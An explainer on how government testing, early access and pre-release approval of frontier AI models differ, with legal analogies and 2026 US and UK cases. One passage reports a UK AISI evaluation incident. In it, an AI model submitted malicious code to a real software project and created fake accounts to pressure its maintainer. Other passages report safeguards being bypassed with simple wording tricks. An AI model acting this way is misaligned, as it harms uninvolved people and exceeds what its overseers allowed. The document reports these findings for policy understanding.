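# Government Testing, Early Access and Approval Before AI Release: How to Tell Them Apart

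## What happens between building an AI model and releasing it

Government testing, early access and approval are three ways a government can be involved with an advanced AI model before the public can use it. In *testing*, a government body examines the model and reports what it can do or how well its protections against misuse work. *Early access* lets chosen organisations use the model before others, usually so they can prepare defences. *Approval before release* legally requires the developer to get an authority's permission before releasing the model.

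A new road bridge shows the difference between testing, early access and approval. The county's engineers may test the bridge by driving loaded lorries across it and measuring how far the deck sags, but the owner can open it that same afternoon whatever they find. The fire brigade may get two weeks of early access to work out new routes before ordinary drivers arrive. If the law says that no car may cross until the county signs a certificate, the county has a power of approval. One bridge can go through all three, but testing it or using it early doesn't give the county or the fire brigade a say over when it opens.

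### From trained model to public product

The models at issue are *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced in existence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frontier AI as "general-purpose systems capable of performing a wide range of tasks", in contrast to the narrow systems for which standards bodies wrote most of their AI risk rules. The "general-purpose" part of the definition is stable, but a model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear, so a list of frontier models needs a date.

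Training mainly produces a set of *weights*, which are billions of numbers, or more, that the training process has adjusted until the model gives useful output. The weights can be stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model.

*Safeguards* are whatever the developer adds to keep people from using the model for harm. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusing requests for help with a nerve agent. Others surround the model in the developer's own service, such as filters that scan questions and answers, identity checks on customers, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts. An evaluator may want to test with the safeguards off, to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them, or with them on, to see whether anyone can get past them. The two tests can give very different results for the same model. Ziosi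 and colleagues add that a frontier system's capabilities also depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software it works with. A test result therefore describes only the version of the model and the set-up that were tested.

The large developers follow much the same order from training to release, though they may skip a step or stop partway. At first, only the company's own staff use the model. Much *pre-deployment evaluation* happens during this period of internal use. The term covers any testing before general release, whether by the developer, an outside firm or a government. The developer may then offer a *limited preview* to selected customers only. At *general release*, any customer or member of the public may use the model, through an app or through a connection that lets other software send it requests.

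Through all of these stages, the developer can keep the weights on its own computers. It can then add a filter if problems appear, limit which customers have access, or switch the model off. Some developers also publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight", and they may do this separately from launching the product. For example, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, records the August 2026 release of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, separately from the publication of its weights.

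Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Copies remain on machines the developer doesn't control, the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply, and a reasonably skilled user can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A government that evaluates an open-weight model after publication, as the American testing centre did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, can warn people about it but cannot recall it. This is the main practical argument for checking early, and it is much weaker for a model that the developer can still withdraw.

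### Who tests and who makes binding rules

The body that appears most often in American cases has had three names. The United States and the United Kingdom each created an AI safety institute during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that it was turning the institute into the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

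The last change almost certainly came from an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". NIST used the centre's new name on a careers page it updated the next day. Commerce seems to have made no separate announcement, so the evidence for the connection is the timing and the wording.

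The order defines "Super Intelligence", or SI, as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and it applies only to non-statutory documents of the executive branch (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An "SI evaluation" on a government website is therefore an AI evaluation, and need not involve superintelligence in the industry's sense of a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Older federal documents keep the older names, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", so readers will see both terms for some time.

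CAISSI, a centre at NIST, tests AI models by agreement with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, leading companies work with the centre "on a voluntary basis" when it evaluates their models before deployment. CAISSI does not grant licences and cannot order a developer to delay a release. The Commerce Department has binding powers over exports, but a different bureau exercises them.

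Who directs the centre is harder to say. NIST's careers page has it reporting directly to the NIST director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying an account in The Information, gives a different picture. On that account Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage CAISSI some six months before October 2026, and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House to report to them. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. The same agency's story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.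 (It has not gone entirely silent: NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", roughly how much an AI system improves what its users can do.)

These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and even if accurate, they would not show that CAISI can block a model. They do make it plausible that test results reach political officials before, or instead of, the public. Those officials can put pressure on a company in ways that a measurement laboratory cannot.

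Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and usually goes by UK AISI. It is part of the government's science and technology department. It evaluates advanced models, sometimes with its American counterpart. The two ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation when both still had "Safety" in their names. UK AISI has no power to stop a release either.

Two American security bodies also recur in this report. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency. It collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, which gives it classified knowledge of software attacks that CAISI's unclassified work leaves out. It can issue binding instructions to the agencies that run those networks, but it has no general authority to license a private company's product. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which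 Cairncross heads, is a White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies. Its influence comes from being close to the president, and it has no regulatory powers over AI developers.

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, is the only one of the five bodies with binding powers aimed at AI developers in general. It enforces the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that binds companies offering general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are headquartered. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model, impose fines and restrict a model's sale in the EU. Having these enforcement powers does not by itself make a body a licensing authority that must approve each release in advance.

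### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of its ability to find flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme named Project Glasswing. Such a model can help a bank's engineers find and repair a flaw in their systems, or help a thief find the same flaw. Whoever has the model first gains an advantage, so the order in which people get access matters more than it did for models that mostly wrote essays and code.

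Anthropic took this decision itself. No authority had refused permission, because no American law required the company to ask for any.

One company's restraint could not settle the matter for long. Axios reported that spring, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, that Mythos was the first model to set off a panic in Washington and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched its capabilities. On his first day back in office, Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, which required developers to carry out safety evaluations. Fifteen months later, his White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before their release.

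"Vetting" covered several incompatible plans. One was a formal government review, possibly with a veto. Some officials preferred a system in which the government would see new models first but could not block them. Separately, the White House cyber office was working on a framework that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. That rule would not directly affect what companies could sell to anyone else. In the same week, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. Axios described the White House as preparing to become a "gatekeeper", a term that fits only the review with a veto.

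In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

### What a wrong label costs

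A developer's obligations depend on whether a government check counts as testing, early access or approval. A lawyer who mistakes a voluntary test for a licence may delay a product for weeks without legal need, or may assume that completing the test will protect the company if the model later does damage. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because a company that treats a binding order as optional breaks the law.

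Customers are more likely to trust government testing too much than too little. A hospital choosing a model may read "tested by the US government" as proof of quality. Given CAISI's focus, a model could raise no concerns in any of the agency's evaluations and still misread a patient's notes. The hospital would need to know what the testers examined, which version they tested, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

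A legislator who believes the government already approves AI models has little reason to write a law requiring approval. One who campaigns to abolish AI licensing may find no statute to repeal, only agreements that the companies signed and could leave. Both would overlook questions about the voluntary testing that does take place, such as who sees the results and what officials do with them.

The public mostly needs to know whom to hold responsible. People who think officials clear every model will blame the government for a harmful release that a company decided on alone, or feel reassured by a check that nobody carried out. They can also credit the government for a company's caution, for example by mistaking Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview for a government ban.

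## Questions that separate testing, early access and approval

A programme's official name is a poor guide to its legal effect. In American merger control, for example, "clearance" is the step at which two agencies agree which of them will examine a deal, so officials can "clear" a merger before either agency has studied it closely.

Ten questions help tell these arrangements apart, whatever they are called. The answers to the first two usually settle whether a government can stop a release, and the answers to the other eight show what kind of arrangement it is.

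1. May the developer lawfully release the model if no authority has said yes?
2. What happens to a developer that refuses to take part?
3. What is the legal basis?
4. What is the access for?
5. Who receives the model?
6. Is there a pass mark?
7. Who has to prove what?
8. What does silence at the deadline mean?
9. What document comes out at the end?
10. Can anyone appeal?

### Whether release needs a yes, and what refusal costs

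The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355* prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval for it "is effective". An AI law that creates an approval power will contain a similar rule, forbidding some act without permission. Without such a rule, an agency can test models for years and still have no legal say over their release.

A government can test a product without deciding whether it may be sold, as the United States does with its crash-test ratings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) drives new cars into a fixed barrier at 35 mph, among other tests, and gives them one to five stars. Dealers can sell a car that gets one star. They can also sell a model that NHTSA has not put through a particular test, with a label that reads "Not Rated".

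Another question is which act the law forbids. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses approval rules that could apply before a company trains a model, before it publishes the weights, or before it lets customers use the model through the company's own service. A developer might need permission for one of these but not the others.

Whether a company can refuse testing hardly comes up with crash tests, because NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer. An agency can't get an unreleased AI model this way, since the weights are on the developer's computers, so it needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels access. If a developer can decline and still release on schedule, the programme is voluntary.

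Merger law requires companies planning a large enough merger to notify the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*, a company that fails to do so owes up to $10,000 for each day of the violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum to more than $50,000 a day.

A reader needs to ask both whether the law requires a step and whether release depends on it, because the answers can differ. A drug company doesn't have to apply for approval unless it wants to sell the drug. A developer under a reporting law may be free to release its model at any time but still be fined for not telling the government.

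### What the other eight questions reveal

A programme's legal basis shows who must comply with it. A statute can bind every developer in the country, while a contract binds only the companies that signed it and may let them leave. An executive order directs federal agencies, and can generally bind a private company only if a statute authorises it.

Testing and early access differ in the purpose of the access. Dates alone can't distinguish them, because an evaluator and a water company preparing its defences may have the same model in the same weeks. The list of recipients helps, and it also shows who could leak the model or gain a commercial advantage from it. Merger law addresses a similar concern by exempting companies' filings from public-records requests.

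A pass mark is the minimum result a product must reach to avoid some consequence. Crash ratings have a scale but no failing grade. Drug law sets a pass mark by requiring the maker to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the statute defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. Some thresholds only sort products into groups, so an AI model that crosses a capability threshold may not have failed anything and may simply have become eligible for a programme.

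The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for frontier models, because a test covers only one version in one set-up. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a case from the early years of American drug regulation, when the government had to prove that a seller intended to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract, but the jury found for Barlett. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, Congress moved the burden to manufacturers, who then had to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

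The 1938 law also shows why it matters what happens when the authority does not respond. According to Clarke, in *50 Years*, a company could sell its drug 60 days after filing if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object. Nobody had to approve the drug, although Meadows describes such drugs as automatically approved. In substance this was *notification with a waiting period*, in which a company must tell an authority and wait a fixed time, and may then go ahead unless the authority acts.

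Under that rule, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors abroad widely prescribed the sedative for morning sickness, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children. Because the FDA's silence counted as consent, Kelsey had to keep insisting that the company's data were incomplete. Congress changed the rule in 1962. The FDA now has 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and if it misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market.

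The document issued at the end of the process is often the quickest thing to check. An approved aircraft design has a certificate, and a rated car has stars on its price sticker. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) explains that the government sends no formal notice of clearance when a merger has only waited out its 30 days, so the companies have no document to show. When a company says that the government has "approved" its model, readers can ask what the document is called and which law it cites.

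Finally, a right of appeal usually means that someone has made a legally binding decision. A company whose drug the FDA rejects has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. In merger cases, by contrast, the government must go to court to stop a deal. A programme with no appeal may have no decision to challenge, as with a voluntary test, or it may give officials real power without protecting the developer. The answer to the question about lawful release distinguishes these two cases.

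### Forms between a test and a licence

Most government checks on products fall somewhere between a voluntary test and a full licence.

A *reporting duty* requires a company to give information to the government or the public, but doesn't restrict when it can release a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how AI regulation might start with such duties and tighten over time. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. Later, regulators might require a risk assessment before training, then pre-approve certain training runs, and eventually decide whether a high-risk model could go on the market, which Belfield calls "release gate regulation". A company could comply with the early steps for years without needing permission to release a model.

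Carmakers have a similar duty to disclose. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program NCAP Safety Labeling* (2006) required manufacturers to put crash-test information on the price stickers of new cars built from September 2007. It did not require a good rating, so anyone who calls a programme "mandatory" should say exactly what companies must do.

Under *self-certification*, the company itself declares that its product meets the legal standard. Cars are sold in the United States this way. In a letter interpreting its rules, NHTSA says that it "does not approve or certify vehicles" and instead tests some of them periodically for compliance. The manufacturer vouches that a car meets the legal minimum, and the government's star ratings show how well it performs beyond that. NHTSA (2020) adds that the test procedures in its standards govern the agency's own checks. A manufacturer doesn't have to design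 every car so that those tests can be run on it.

In *third-party certification*, an outside body does the assessment. The certification's value depends on who chooses and pays that body. Certification may be a legal condition of sale or just a selling point, so a reader still has to ask whether release can go ahead without it.

Aviation combines the two. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019) lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise a design or production organisation to certify that aircraft meet federal standards, and then rely on that certification. The FAA must examine the organisation first, and the government can still revoke certificates. But the organisation may have designed the aircraft itself, in which case the arrangement is close to self-certification.

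Merger review is a clear example of notification with a waiting period. Both companies file information about their businesses and then wait 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers cash directly to shareholders). The Federal Trade Commission, which shares this work with the Justice Department, can end the wait early, let it run out, or send a "second request" for more documents. After a second request, the companies can't close the deal until they have substantially complied and then, typically, waited another 30 days. They may then merge unless the agency gets a court order blocking the deal.

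The end of the waiting period gives the companies less protection than an approval might. Under the merger statute, the government can bring a case later even if it did nothing during the 30 days, though the law firm Freshfields notes that the agencies have very rarely done so. A developer under a similar AI rule could plan its launch for day 31, but the agency could still take action against it afterward.

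*Product approval* requires official permission for each product. Drugs are the simplest case, while aircraft need several kinds of permission. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers manufacturing to that design, and an airworthiness certificate covers the individual aircraft. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44711* forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues only if the aircraft matches its certified design. The law therefore enforces design approval indirectly, through the certificate for each aircraft. Aviation law also provides a supplemental certificate for design changes. An approval law for AI would need some equivalent, because developers often alter a model after release and officials would have to decide which changes need new approval.

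*Licensing of the developer* applies to the company. An airline needs an operating certificate, and each of its planes needs a separate airworthiness certificate. A licensed AI developer might be free to release any number of models, or might still need approval for each one.

A *power to withdraw* takes effect after release. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug if new evidence shows that it is unsafe, normally after offering the company a hearing. If the danger is imminent, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. Such a power can exist without an approval stage. Under the 1906 drug law, for example, the government could act only against products already on the market. For AI, the power is much more effective while the developer holds the only copies of the weights.

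The same body of law can require notification at one stage and approval at another. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after sending the FDA the required information, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. This is notification with a waiting period. To sell the drug, the company needs approval. An AI law could similarly require 30 days' notice before a limited preview and approval before general release.

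### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer plans to submit a new model to a government agency on day 0, and the agency has 30 days with it. The danger is that the model might be able to break into the control software of water-treatment plants.

The example assumes that testing and early access are voluntary and that the developer has not promised to wait for the results. Early access gives the model to 20 water companies as well as the agency. The notification law works like merger control, so the agency can extend the wait by asking for more information but needs a court order to block the release. The approval law forbids release without written approval.

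| What happens | Testing | Early access | Notification with a waiting period | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency finds nothing | Release is lawful, as it was on day 0. The agency can report what it tested. | Release is lawful. The water companies have had time to check their systems. | Release is lawful from day 31, or sooner if the agency ends the wait early. | Release is lawful only once the agency issues its approval. |
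| The agency finds a serious danger | Release is still lawful. The agency can warn the developer and urge it to wait. | Release is still lawful. The water companies can make repairs and ask for more time. | Release is lawful from day 31 unless the agency has extended the wait or won a court order. | The agency refuses, and release is unlawful. The developer can fix the problem and reapply, or appeal. |
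| The agency says nothing by day 31 | Release is lawful. Nobody can infer that the model is safe. | Release is lawful. The water companies have still had their 30 days. | Release is lawful because the wait is over. The agency may still bring a case later. | Release is unlawful. The developer can press for a decision. |
| The agency never receives the model | Release is lawful. No government test result exists. | Release is lawful. The water companies start their repairs when attackers get the model. | Release is unlawful because the clock never started. The developer risks a penalty. | Release is unlawful because there is nothing to approve. |

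If the agency finds nothing, the outcome looks much the same under all four arrangements, with the model going on sale after about a month. A reader therefore can't learn much about the law from a news report that a model "passed government review and launched." Cases that go less smoothly are more useful. Notification and approval differ in what happens when the agency doesn't respond, while notification and a voluntary test differ in what happens when the developer submits nothing.

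Testing and early access have the same legal result in every row, so no amount of reading about the release rules will distinguish them.

A real rule would need to define its dates more carefully. The merger wait ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the 30th day, or at the end of the next working day if the 30th falls on a weekend or public holiday. The starting point matters even more, because a 30-day limit may last for months if an agency can declare a submission incomplete and restart the count.

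### Programmes that do several things at once

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, does not fit into any single column of the table. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists three things that developers may do under the order's voluntary framework. They can consult the government on whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a *covered frontier model*, give the government access to such a model, and help choose the *trusted partners*, the organisations that will receive it early.

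The designation, government access and the choice of trusted partners need separate descriptions. The designation depends on a classified test with a threshold. Crossing it brings a model into the programme but doesn't ban the model. Government access may be used for testing, preparing defences, or both. Choosing trusted partners is a way of organising early access.

The order's 30-day period is also less like a merger waiting period than it looks. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes the clause, which gives the government access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The period is a maximum, and it counts back from the partners' access, which comes before general release. The order does not make skipping the period unlawful. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government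 Review of AI Models* quotes another clause, which rules out any reading that would authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". As the order is written, the programme is voluntary testing and early access.

A voluntary programme can still put heavy pressure on a company. Steptoe's *President Trump issues executive order on advanced AI review* suggests that developers who take part may face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government faster. This is a law firm's forecast, not a term of the order, but if it proves right, developers that stay out will miss those advantages. The FTC describes a stronger kind of pressure in merger control, where companies sometimes abandon a deal when they learn that the agency is likely to challenge it, even though no court has ruled against it.

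The pressure on a developer depends on what it would lose by refusing and who could take it away. If refusing only slows sales to the government, the developer loses a benefit but can still release its model to everyone else. If officials threaten to use an unrelated power to keep the model off the market, the programme may amount to *de facto licensing*, meaning developers in practice cannot release without government consent even though no law requires it. The programme's text is not enough to establish this, because it depends on what officials said and did.

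Two other cases cause confusion. A government department may refuse to buy any model that has not passed a test, but the developer can still sell the model to others. A developer may also sign a contract promising not to release a model until an agency finishes testing it. Breaking that promise could end the relationship or lead to a lawsuit, but the duty comes from the contract, so a competitor that signed nothing can release its own model without waiting.

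A law still requires approval even if the regulator has approved every application within a week. The regulator can refuse the next one, and a company that releases without applying breaks the law.

### Why adding up a score would mislead

Adding up the answers to the ten questions can give a misleading measure of how heavy a programme's oversight is. Suppose a programme earns one point each for a statute, a pass mark, a deadline, a certificate, an appeals panel and the power to stop a release. A carefully designed voluntary testing scheme could score five by having all but the last. A one-line law that says "no model may be released without the minister's signature" would score only two, for the statute and the power to stop a release, although only the minister can keep a model off the market.

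An appeals panel and a clear pass mark both limit what officials can do, so a programme with them may control developers less than one without them. A deadline for officials helps the developer much more if a missed deadline counts as approval than if it counts as refusal.

NHTSA combines its crash tests into one overall score, which works because the tests all concern the risk of injury. But if testers notice a fuel leak or a door that opens in a crash, NHTSA puts a warning symbol beside the rating and does not count the problem in the score, so a car can have a high star rating and a known safety concern. A single score for an AI programme would hide more, because it would combine measures of different things. The answers are more useful listed separately, with the one about lawful release first.

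## Recognising government testing before release

In the United States and Britain, governments normally test unreleased AI models by agreement with the developer. The developer decides which version the testers receive and how long they have it. The testers decide which dangers to look for and how to measure them. To judge a test result, a reader has to know how both sides made those choices.

### The agreement

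The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Its successor, CAISI, later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson in May 2026 as saying that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". A memorandum of understanding (MOU) records what two parties intend to do, often without creating legally enforceable duties.

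On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST said that the agreements allow for evaluation before release, assessment after release, and other research. It also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That total appears to include tests done after release, because NIST gave it directly after a sentence about work both before and after release. NIST did not break the total down by developer or model.

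Signing is voluntary, and NIST did not mention any promise by the companies to hold back a model until testing ends.

Later that month, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about the three new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST's list of the centre's news has no entry for them, although the copy NIST emailed to subscribers survives. The removal makes the agreements harder for outsiders to find and check, but doesn't by itself end them.

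Britain relies on consent too. The government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with UK AISI, and the institute has a separate research partnership with Google DeepMind. Microsoft announced agreements with both countries' institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

### What the developer supplies

NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Reduced safeguards may still be substantial. For a July 2026 report, CAISI measured the hacking skills of three American models without their usual external filters, but the refusals trained into their weights were still active. Someone who stole the weights and trained those refusals away might find the models more capable at hacking than CAISI did.

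Testers also need access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *black-box* access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. *White-box* access gives testers full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and limited information about the model, which they frequently can't verify.

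Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Charnock and colleagues note that seeing a model's word probabilities can let an outsider work out its size and design, and that supervising visitors takes staff time. They think companies could manage most of the risk with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, all of which other industries use. But under a voluntary agreement, the company decides how much access to give. If CAISI asks for another fortnight or for permission to retrain the model and the company refuses, CAISI can test with the access it has or decline to test.

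### What the testers choose

For its 2026 comparisons, CAISI accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, much as a paying customer would. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. NIST says these specialists regularly give feedback on evaluations. The May agreements also provide for testing in classified settings, which matters for the separate cyber test under Executive Order 14409.

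Testing can itself be dangerous, especially when testers have asked for a model with its protections off. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. MLex reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were involved and that the institute changed its testing rules afterwards. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

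The testers also choose which risks to test for. For CAISI, these are mainly the cyber, biological and chemical dangers that NIST names in its list of the centre's duties.

Most tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. CAISI often uses ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which tests a model on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Causing a crash earns some credit, and running any code the attacker chooses earns the most.

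A *cyber range* is closer to a real break-in. UK AISI and CAISI have used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model must complete 32 steps to get through it, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

### Feedback and publication

The testers then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Its *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies strengthened their security after work by CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's account describes flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on the market, that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The company fixed them within one business day.

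That is testing at its most useful, and it didn't require any power over release. A company has good reason to fix a security flaw that an attacker could use against its customers, but less reason to act on a finding that would mean months of delay.

Testers may publish a full report, a short summary or nothing. Despite the 40 or more evaluations, NIST's news list includes only a handful of reports on named models. UK AISI has also pooled its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses two years of tests to describe how the most advanced systems are changing. Pooling lets an institute inform the public without showing attackers where a particular product is weak, but a hospital can't use pooled results to check the model it is about to buy.

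### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each developer had the findings before launch, and the institutes published them afterwards. The Claude results came out about four weeks after the model's release. UK AISI posted the o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model.

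Each institute ran its own tests, which complemented the other's. The tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and for Claude they also covered the strength of the safeguards. The institutes ran the same tests on older models to make the scores easier to interpret. o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Both institutes found that they could routinely get past the safeguards on the version of Claude they tested by using known tricks for wording a request.

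The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and said that more of either could have changed the conclusions. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their own software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The 45% score, achieved with this help, was a reasonable guide to how o1 compared with its predecessors, but it couldn't establish the most that o1 could do. Neither institute declared either model safe to release.

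### Testing Chinese models after release

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model than GLM-5.3, looks similar but came too late to affect the release. Z.ai published the weights for anyone to download on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI did not test the service Z.ai sells to customers, and it warns that testing that service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

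These are some of the scores, in per cent. CAISI ran the three American models without their surrounding filters.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hard security puzzles (CTF-Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
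| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on the science questions, but little more than half as high on building attacks. A headline about how far Chinese models lag therefore depends heavily on which tests were used.

CAISI combines such scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model gets one number for ability, θ, and each task gets one for difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal and rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI estimates these numbers together from all its results and rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or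 a chance of about 91%.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. For hacking alone, CAISI matched it with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. UK AISI found the same on short hacking tasks, but GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the institute's longer simulated break-ins. UK AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

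The timing was slightly different for Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment gave defenders a few days' notice before the weights were due, but neither government could make Moonshot wait.

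CAISI published its assessment of the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, about five weeks after the model's release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, cite it in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* alongside their own tests. In those tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

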